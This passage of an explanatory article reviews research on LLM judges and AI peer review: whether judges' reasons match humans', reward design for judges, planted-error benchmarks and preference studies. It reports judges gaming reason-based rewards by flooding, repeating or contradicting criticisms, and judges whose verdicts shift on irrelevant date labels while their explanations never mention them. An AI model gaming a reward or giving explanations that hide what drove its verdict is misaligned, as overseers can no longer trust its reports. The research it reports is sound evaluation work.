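o3-mini liked B's emoji and the way it labelled its options. It also gave B credit for a heading that promised advertisements of under 100 characters, without counting the characters in either answer. Its verdict was right and its rationale consistency was 0%, against 75% for o3.

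The human checklist can also be disputed. The user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words, and A's four advertisements together come to fewer than 100 words. A judge who took the limit to be in words would reject the third fault and lose marks for it.

Across 19 models, those with more accurate verdicts generally had higher rationale consistency too, so verdict accuracy was somewhat informative about reasons. There were large exceptions, though. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but had roughly half the rationale consistency, and Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but had much lower consistency. Even the best models reached only about 40% consistency.

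That 40% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which the study does not report. The checklist pools three people's comments, and one person might well cover less than half of it. In peer review, which is a different task, one human reviewer covered about a quarter of another's criticisms. The researchers showed that two language models gave nearly identical consistency scores when they did the matching (R² = 0.98). Model rankings also stayed fairly similar on 207 creative-writing cases with other annotators. Neither check shows that people would accept the matches, because two language models can make the same mistakes.

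Wang, Liu and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when a judge gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. Elsewhere in AI safety, the term usually describes a more alarming case, in which a model behaves well during training as a strategy for pursuing other goals later. Nothing in this study suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything. It seems to have chosen the right answer based on formatting.

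### What happens when training rewards only the verdict

Developers train judges by rewarding them for choosing the answer that people preferred. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared this with a reward that also depended on the judge's reasons. A wrong verdict earned zero. A correct verdict earned the average precision of the judge's list of reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match people's come first.

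| Training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Both methods earned almost the same reward for verdicts during training, but the judge rewarded only for verdicts gave worse reasons than it had before training. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% to 62% of its reasons. In one coding case, the human experts faulted an answer for recommending a command option that was wrong or didn't exist, while this judge praised the same answer for using the real option. Its reasons probably got worse because careful checking takes effort and brought no extra reward. Any list of reasons got full reward if the final choice was right.

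Unsurprisingly, rewarding human-like reasons produced more of them on the same kind of data, though the gain on creative writing was only 1.4 percentage points. Better evidence comes from RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that score only verdicts. Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised the smaller judge's average score on the two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9%, and the larger judge's from 80.3% to 84.6%. A chatbot trained with the larger judge rewarded for both scored 69% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62% for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

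These gains suggest that human reasons contain information that human verdicts leave out, but they don't show that the reasons have to come from humans. A checklist of four faults gives a model far more information per case than a single label of right or wrong, and an equally good checklist from another source might have worked just as well.

The January study, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tried a similar reward and also got better verdicts, though the improvement was smaller. It reports an average over seven benchmarks of 64.8% with the extra reward and 61.6% without it, but the seven published scores behind the first figure average only 63.4%. The judge also used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

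Rewarding a judge for its reasons creates new ways to game the reward. When the January researchers rewarded recall, the judge learned to produce a huge number of criticisms. When they switched to F1 and trained for longer, it started repeating the same criticism. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding reasons alone, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

### Several good reasons for one verdict

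Two people can reject the same paper for different and equally good reasons, so a model's reason isn't necessarily flawed if it doesn't match the human's. This also means that we can't infer from matching scores that the model and the human had the same reasons.

The objection does make a human baseline essential. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) provides one for moral judgements. Seven models and a pool of five people judged 500 short scenarios, with three of the people on each scenario. For many scenarios, the models and people also chose their reasons from a fixed list. The three strongest models agreed with the human majority on 88% to 89% of verdicts. Where judges could pick several reasons, the researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of reasons both chose by the number either chose. For everyday wrongdoing,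 this overlap averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. Between two of the strongest models, it was 0.69.

People and models gave different reasons for the same verdicts, but most of that difference also exists between one person and another. The 0.35 alone makes the models look much more different from people than they are.

In one scenario, a driver refuses to pay a toll in cash "because I stole this car". All three people who judged the excuse rejected it, as did all the models. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong. Both reasons are defensible, but they lead to different verdicts on other cases. In another scenario, someone says the dog doesn't need a walk today because it had one yesterday, which is a poor excuse but not an immoral one. All the human annotators rejected it as irrelevant. Several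 models rejected it as morally wrong, and one model accepted it.

Human reasons may vary more than machine ones. *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026), a study presented at the information systems conference AMCIS, had two cybersecurity experts and two language models rate 71 short explanations using the same rubric. The models' written justifications were closer to each other in meaning and more consistent in structure than the experts', which varied more even when the experts gave the same rating. With two people and two models, this is only weak evidence, and the measure of closeness in meaning, cosine similarity between texts, may partly reflect that language models write alike.

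### Reasons written after the decision

People may also decide first and find their reasons afterwards. In Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues' *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a set of 2,205 comparisons of chatbot answers in seven languages, annotators chose an answer on each criterion and wrote a justification. Someone who chose on a general impression would still have had to write one. A model that matched that justification might not match what led the person to choose the answer.

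This is a good reason to be careful with phrases such as "the human judgement process", which Wang, Liu and colleagues use for what their checklists capture. It matters less for most uses of a critique. In the invented example, the test data either leaked into the training set or didn't, and the authors need to know about it even if the reviewer had already disliked the paper for its prose. The training results also suggest that human reasons have something to do with which answer is better, since otherwise rewarding a judge for giving them should not have improved its verdicts.

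Asking for reasons may also change the decision. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that annotators look more carefully when they have to explain themselves. But Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve model judges and found that asking for written reasons did not consistently bring their verdicts closer to human ones. The judges also wrote reasons that fitted their own verdicts even when people had preferred the other answer, so a coherent critique is poor evidence that its verdict is right.

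### Stated and operative reasons

The same doubt applies to models with more force, because researchers can test it by experiment. A model's stated reasons, the ones it writes down, may differ from its operative reasons, which are whatever produced the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to pairs of answers, such as dates of 2025 and 1950, and then swapped the labels. Nothing else changed, so any shift in the verdict had to come from the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o was 30 percentage points more likely to choose the first answer when that answer had the newer date, and its explanations never mentioned the date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. Two open models cited the dates in about half of their explanations of factual answers,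 but their verdicts shifted just as much.

All six models are old, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also used only 100 pairs from each dataset. Still, effects this large show that a judge can give sensible reasons about content while something else changes its verdict. Rationale consistency would still be high if those reasons happened to match a human's.

It is much harder to show that a stated reason did influence the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which has models rank summaries, treats a direct test as infeasible because nobody can control everything in a text that might influence the judge, so it uses a weaker test called cue invariance. The researchers change irrelevant labels, such as one marking a summary as written by a language model, and check whether the verdict or measurable features of the explanation change. A judge that fails this test is unreliable,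 but one that passes may still be influenced by things its explanation leaves out.

Researchers can test whether a particular criticism affected a score by fixing the fault it describes. If a model's review attributes a low score to a missing baseline, they can add the comparison, leave everything else alone and ask for a new score. If the score stays the same, that is evidence against the stated reason, but it isn't conclusive, because other faults may have been enough to produce the same score, and scores vary between runs.

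How much the reasons behind a score matter depends on what the critique is for. Authors can use a true criticism even if it didn't affect the score. But someone who wants to predict how the model will judge future papers needs to know what determines its scores, and a match between its criticisms and a human's doesn't show that.

### When matching verdicts are enough

Agreement on verdicts is enough for an editor who only has to decide which papers to read first. Reviewers A and B would be equally useful to that editor, unless authors began tailoring their papers to one of them.

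It also helps to average the verdicts, as researchers do when they rank whole systems. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and language models rated samples of chatbot behaviour for traits such as guardedness. On single samples, the correlation between human and machine ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. It rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each chatbot. However, averaging would not remove a bias that every machine judge shares.

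Agreement among machine judges does not show that they agree with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner? (2026)*, a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, used three machine judges to rate legal reasoning produced under several set-ups. The judges ranked the set-ups consistently. They also agreed with one another far more (an alpha of 0.41) than three human annotators did (0.09) on how comprehensive the reasoning was in each case. But each judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human average. The annotators agreed so little that their average is an unreliable standard, and no judge could have matched it closely.

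Agreement on verdicts is not enough when the reasons will be used to train a model or to revise text automatically. If verdicts agree because different faults tend to occur together, training can break that link by pushing a model towards whatever earns the reward. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked three models whether chatbot answers to medical questions left out anything a patient needed, and compared the results with clinicians' notes. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission in only 25% of cases. Their concerns partly overlapped in 45% and were entirely different in 30%.

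These figures probably make models look worse than the best ones are. The judges' verdicts were barely better than chance, so many of the agreements must have been accidental, and GPT-5 Mini made the comparisons after seeing a few examples labelled by people. Still, one case shows the danger. A chatbot gave advice about exercise during pregnancy, and both the clinician and the model marked it as incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's critique was that the answer lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A program that rewrote the answer to address the model's critique would make it longer and still not mention the weights.

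## Judging critique without a human reference

Matching treats the human critique as the standard, which is a problem if the machine's critique is better. Suppose a new model reviews the invented paper and finds twelve real faults, including the leaked test data, the single seed and the missing baseline, but not the unreadable colours. It covers 75% of the first expert's criticisms, but its precision is only 25% because the expert missed the other nine faults. A model that repeated the expert's four criticisms would score 100% on both coverage and precision but be much less useful to the authors.

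Researchers can evaluate critiques without a human reference by asking judges which of two critiques is better, by planting errors in a paper to see whether a reviewer finds them, or by having people rate a critique on its own merits.

### Claude against paid experts

King and Worthington tested whether AI reviews are already better than good human ones. They used 124 draft papers that university researchers had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review papers before they go to a journal. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Ten papers had two reviews, which made 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received high or very high.

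Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions, one with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and the other with a prompt written for the model and access to web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper, seeing each pair in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times, so a judge that always chose the first review would have produced no wins.

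GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of the 134 comparisons. In the other two, its choice depended on the order of the reviews. Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each, without knowing that some of the reviews were by AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 cases.

King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). A claim counted as wrong only if the paper contained evidence against it, so vague criticisms such as M6 would rarely count as errors, although the published figures don't show that Claude's reviews were vague. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study also counted errors of judgement, and they found that the top-rated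 human reviewers were correct more often than three older models.

### What the judges knew

Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, doubts both the AI and the human judges. Li argues that GPT-5.5 may favour Claude's reviews because AI models think alike, and that the editors could not judge scientific depth without reading the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would.

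To support the claim that models think alike, Li cites *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* by Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026). They had AI systems review 60 ICLR 2026 submissions and compared the review texts using embeddings. Reviews of the same paper had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 when written by AI and 0.81 when written by humans. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

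This is indirect support, because Baumann and colleagues tested models as reviewers of papers, while GPT-5.5 was judging reviews. If GPT and Claude models tend to notice the same faults, GPT-5.5 might well find Claude's criticisms more convincing than an expert's. But some of the similarity is in the phrasing. For instance, Claude used the words "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

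King and Worthington tried to rule out a preference for style. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that Claude's reviews kept their advantage after a model rewrote the human reviews in an AI style, and when the two reviews were similar in length. These checks make it unlikely that polish or length explains such a one-sided result. They don't rule out a shared view of which faults matter, since rewriting a review leaves its criticisms the same.

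The editors are better evidence on that point, because they were not trained on the same text as Claude. But GPT-5.5's overall rankings and the editors' choices both relied on the reviews alone. Anyone who read only the reviews of the invented paper would see complaints that test data had leaked and that the authors had not released their code. Both sound serious, and the reviews would not show that one is true and the other false.

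GPT-5.5 later repeated the comparison with the full papers and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). But GPT-5.5 may have shared Claude's priorities, and the human judges had not read the papers, so the study had no judgments from people who knew the papers well.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports two more objections from other researchers, that a language model had generated the criteria for comparing the reviews and that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' fields. King and Worthington asked experts to look over the criteria but, as Erz notes, did not compare them with criteria that people had written independently.

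### Asking authors and reviewers

Authors know their own papers, and reviewers have at least read them. The AAAI-26 organisers asked both groups, along with the senior committee members who oversee the reviews, to rate individual reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. Their largest advantages and all three disadvantages were:

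| Criterion | AI advantage (points) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

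The most common complaint about the AI reviews in written comments was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other frequent complaints were nitpicking and excessive length. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, while 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Asking only which review was better would not reveal those omissions.

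The respondents had volunteered and knew which reviews AI had written. The AI reviews also gave no scores, so authors unhappy about a low score could blame only the human reviewers. That might help explain why authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

Studies comparing human and AI reviews have reached different conclusions. Heng Li cites Lemberger and colleagues (2026), who found that authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. King and Worthington cite Rajakumar and colleagues (2026), who studied 119 *BMJ Open* articles and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. King and Worthington also cite Zancanaro and colleagues (2026), who found that two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews were by AI.

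These results can all be right, partly because the studies used different AI reviewers. Biswas and colleagues' system checks a paper's evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticises its own draft. In a test described below, it caught 64% of planted errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Researchers who pasted papers into a chatbot could therefore reach a much less favourable conclusion about AI review. The human reviewers differed too. Harvard paid its reviewers well, while AAAI had to recruit over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before, and some were probably inexperienced.

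The studies also asked different questions, and detail and variety are not the same as overall usefulness. A thorough, polite review could be the most useful one even if it covers a narrower range of problems. Authors' opinions may also depend on what they have to do with a review, since a list of thirty minor points is easy to skim for ideas but tedious to rebut. At AAAI-26, as Li notes, authors did not have to answer every point in the AI review, but many journals require a response to each comment.

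Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not consider AI review better than human review. That is hard to accept as a general conclusion given the AAAI-26 survey, which Li praises for its scale. But Li's narrower point still holds, since none of these studies tested AI reviews in a normal journal process where authors had to respond to them. Li also concedes that authors may prefer whichever review requires less work from them.

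### When rewording changes the rating

Surveying thousands of people is expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to rate reviews for qualities such as depth or fairness. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 such measures on 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. Each review was paired with six AI rewrites that changed the wording but were supposed to keep the content. Three graduate students checked 50 of these pairs, and in 94% of their judgements, both versions would give authors equivalent feedback. A measure of content should therefore give the two versions about the same score.

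The researchers first used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to look for a consistent change in scores. For each pair, they subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. The test ranks these differences by size, ignoring the sign, then adds up the ranks of the increases and the decreases separately. If rewriting has no consistent effect, the two totals should be about equal. For 23 of the 29 measures, the totals differed by more than chance could plausibly explain.

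A difference test can detect shifts too small to matter if there are enough pairs. It can also miss a real shift if there are too few, so a result of "no significant difference" does not show that a measure is stable.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researchers choose a margin δ and start by assuming that the true average shift is at least that large. They call the measure robust only if the data rule out both an average rise of δ or more and an average fall of δ or more. Here they used

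δ = 0.2 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the score differences between originals and rewrites. Only seven measures passed. The table shows four of the 29:

| Measure | Scale | Average change | Margin | Consistent shift found? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0–5 | +0.383 | ±0.082 | Yes | No |
| Analytical depth | 1–10 | −1.192 | ±0.156 | Yes | No |
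| Relevance | 0–5 | +0.012 | ±0.026 | Yes | Yes |
| Number of insights | No upper limit | −0.356 | ±1.058 | No | Yes |

Relevance is in both groups because its shift was real but tiny. The measures in the table moved in different directions, so researchers can't correct for rewording by subtracting a fixed bonus for polish. Most of the robust measures were based on concrete content, such as criticisms or comments on methods, while broad ratings of quality were much less stable.

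"Robust" here refers only to the average. The number of insights often changed by several when only the wording had changed (the differences had a standard deviation of 5.3), but the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. This measure might be good enough for comparing two large groups of reviews, but not for comparing two individual reviews.

The exact counts of 23 and seven are also uncertain. The published results for most of the measures fit a sample of about 960 pairs, although the full set had 4,044. With all the pairs, more measures would probably have shown a consistent shift and at least two more would have passed the equivalence test. The judges were GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed on 24 of the 29 measures. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but anyone using them to compare human and AI reviews should still test them first by having the human reviews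 rewritten, as King and Worthington did.

### Planted errors

Researchers who put an error into a paper know what a reviewer should find. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, did this with papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. They altered formulas, inserted false claims, introduced faulty reasoning and created flaws in experiments or their analysis. Then they checked whether each AI reviewer flagged the altered passage.

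The best system, OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of the errors. It is an open-source program that uses GPT-5.5 to read a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. The summary helps it detect contradictions between passages many pages apart. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% when it reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt.

Running OpenAIReview on six different models and pooling the results raised the share of errors caught to 83.3%. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models detect different errors, which is partly true. But the six together would have caught about 99% if their successes had been independent, so some errors were evidently hard for all of them.

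Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. Their review system caught 63.9% of them overall, with a rate of 76.4% for errors in correctness but only 44.8% for errors concerning significance. This fits the survey respondents' complaint about weak judgement of the big picture. The stage that assesses significance caught 53.2% of the significance errors by itself, so the system found some problems and then left them out of the final review.

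These figures all measure recall, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would score 100%. When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike. They mostly complained that the disliked comments were false alarms or nitpicks, which do not affect recall.

Planted errors also tend to be faults that someone can create by editing the text. It is easy to reverse an inequality, but much harder to make an original idea unoriginal or an important question trivial. Even H1 would be difficult to plant realistically. A researcher could add a sentence saying that the training data included the test examples, but that would disclose the fatal flaw to anyone reading the paper. A real leak might be visible only to someone who compared the training and test files.

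Heng Li makes a similar point about a study that planted errors in clinical trials. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but says the task has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences. A high score therefore shows that a reviewer can catch certain kinds of mistake, but is much weaker evidence that the reviewer would raise the concerns an expert considers most important.

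Nguyen and colleagues also tested reviewers on unaltered papers, using outside signs of quality such as citations, awards and review scores. They paired stronger papers with weaker ones from a set of 74. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. This test also needs no reference critique, but it only counts comments, so it can't show that any of them are right.

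### Rating how strong a critique is

Planting errors works poorly for philosophical arguments, because people often disagree about what counts as an error. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues argue that people can still judge an argument more easily than the question it addresses. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and rated each one by hand. The ratings run from 0 to 1 and include centrality (whether the critique attacks something important to the text), strength (how successfully it does so), correctness, clarity and an overall score.

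One text claims to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two of the critiques reject this argument:

- The first premise already contains an "ought".
- Calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true is already a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

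Both critiques attack the central point, and all three raters gave both a centrality of 1. But the raters scored the first critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, and the second between 0.95 and 1. The first fails because Aunt Dahlia's holding a belief is a fact about her, even if the belief is a moral one. Claude Opus 4, an older model, gave the first critique 0.9 for strength.

Raters can agree about a critique overall but differ on how central and how strong it is. For a critique of an argument about voting systems, one rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same (0.34 and 0.32), and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend using the product of the centrality and strength ratings.

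To test a model as a judge, they look at every pair of critiques of the same text and check whether the model ranks them in the same order as the human rater:

error = (sum of the human rating gaps for wrongly ordered pairs) / (number of pairs)

Confusing critiques rated 0 and 1 therefore costs ten times as much as confusing critiques rated 0.5 and 0.6.

The human standard here is mostly one person's judgement, since Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the next most active rater covered 211. The model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and the long ones by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising from its style who wrote a critique. The raters did not see the source either, but they could often guess when a language model had written one.

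### What each method can replace

A preference study can replace matching when an editor wants to know which of two reviews to send to authors. Planted errors can replace a human list of faults for the kinds that researchers know how to plant. Expert ratings can show whether a critique's points are sound, including those that no human reviewer raised. None of these methods fully replaces a human reference, as two mistakes in the invented model's review illustrate.

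| Method | Would it show that M5 is false? | Would it show that the model missed the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges choose between reviews without reading the paper | No | Perhaps, if the other review mentions the leak, but they can't tell whether it is real |
| Judges who know the paper choose between reviews | Yes, if they check the appendix | Yes, if they know of the leak or the other review mentions it |
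| People who know the paper rate the model's criticisms | Yes, if they check the appendix | Not unless they already know of the leak |
| Researchers plant errors | No | Only if they planted the leak |
| Researchers match the review with the first expert's | No | Yes |

Judges might notice both mistakes and still prefer the model's review overall, and a study that recorded only their preference would not reveal either mistake. Matching the model's review against the first expert's does reveal that the model missed the leak, but only because that expert happened to find it.
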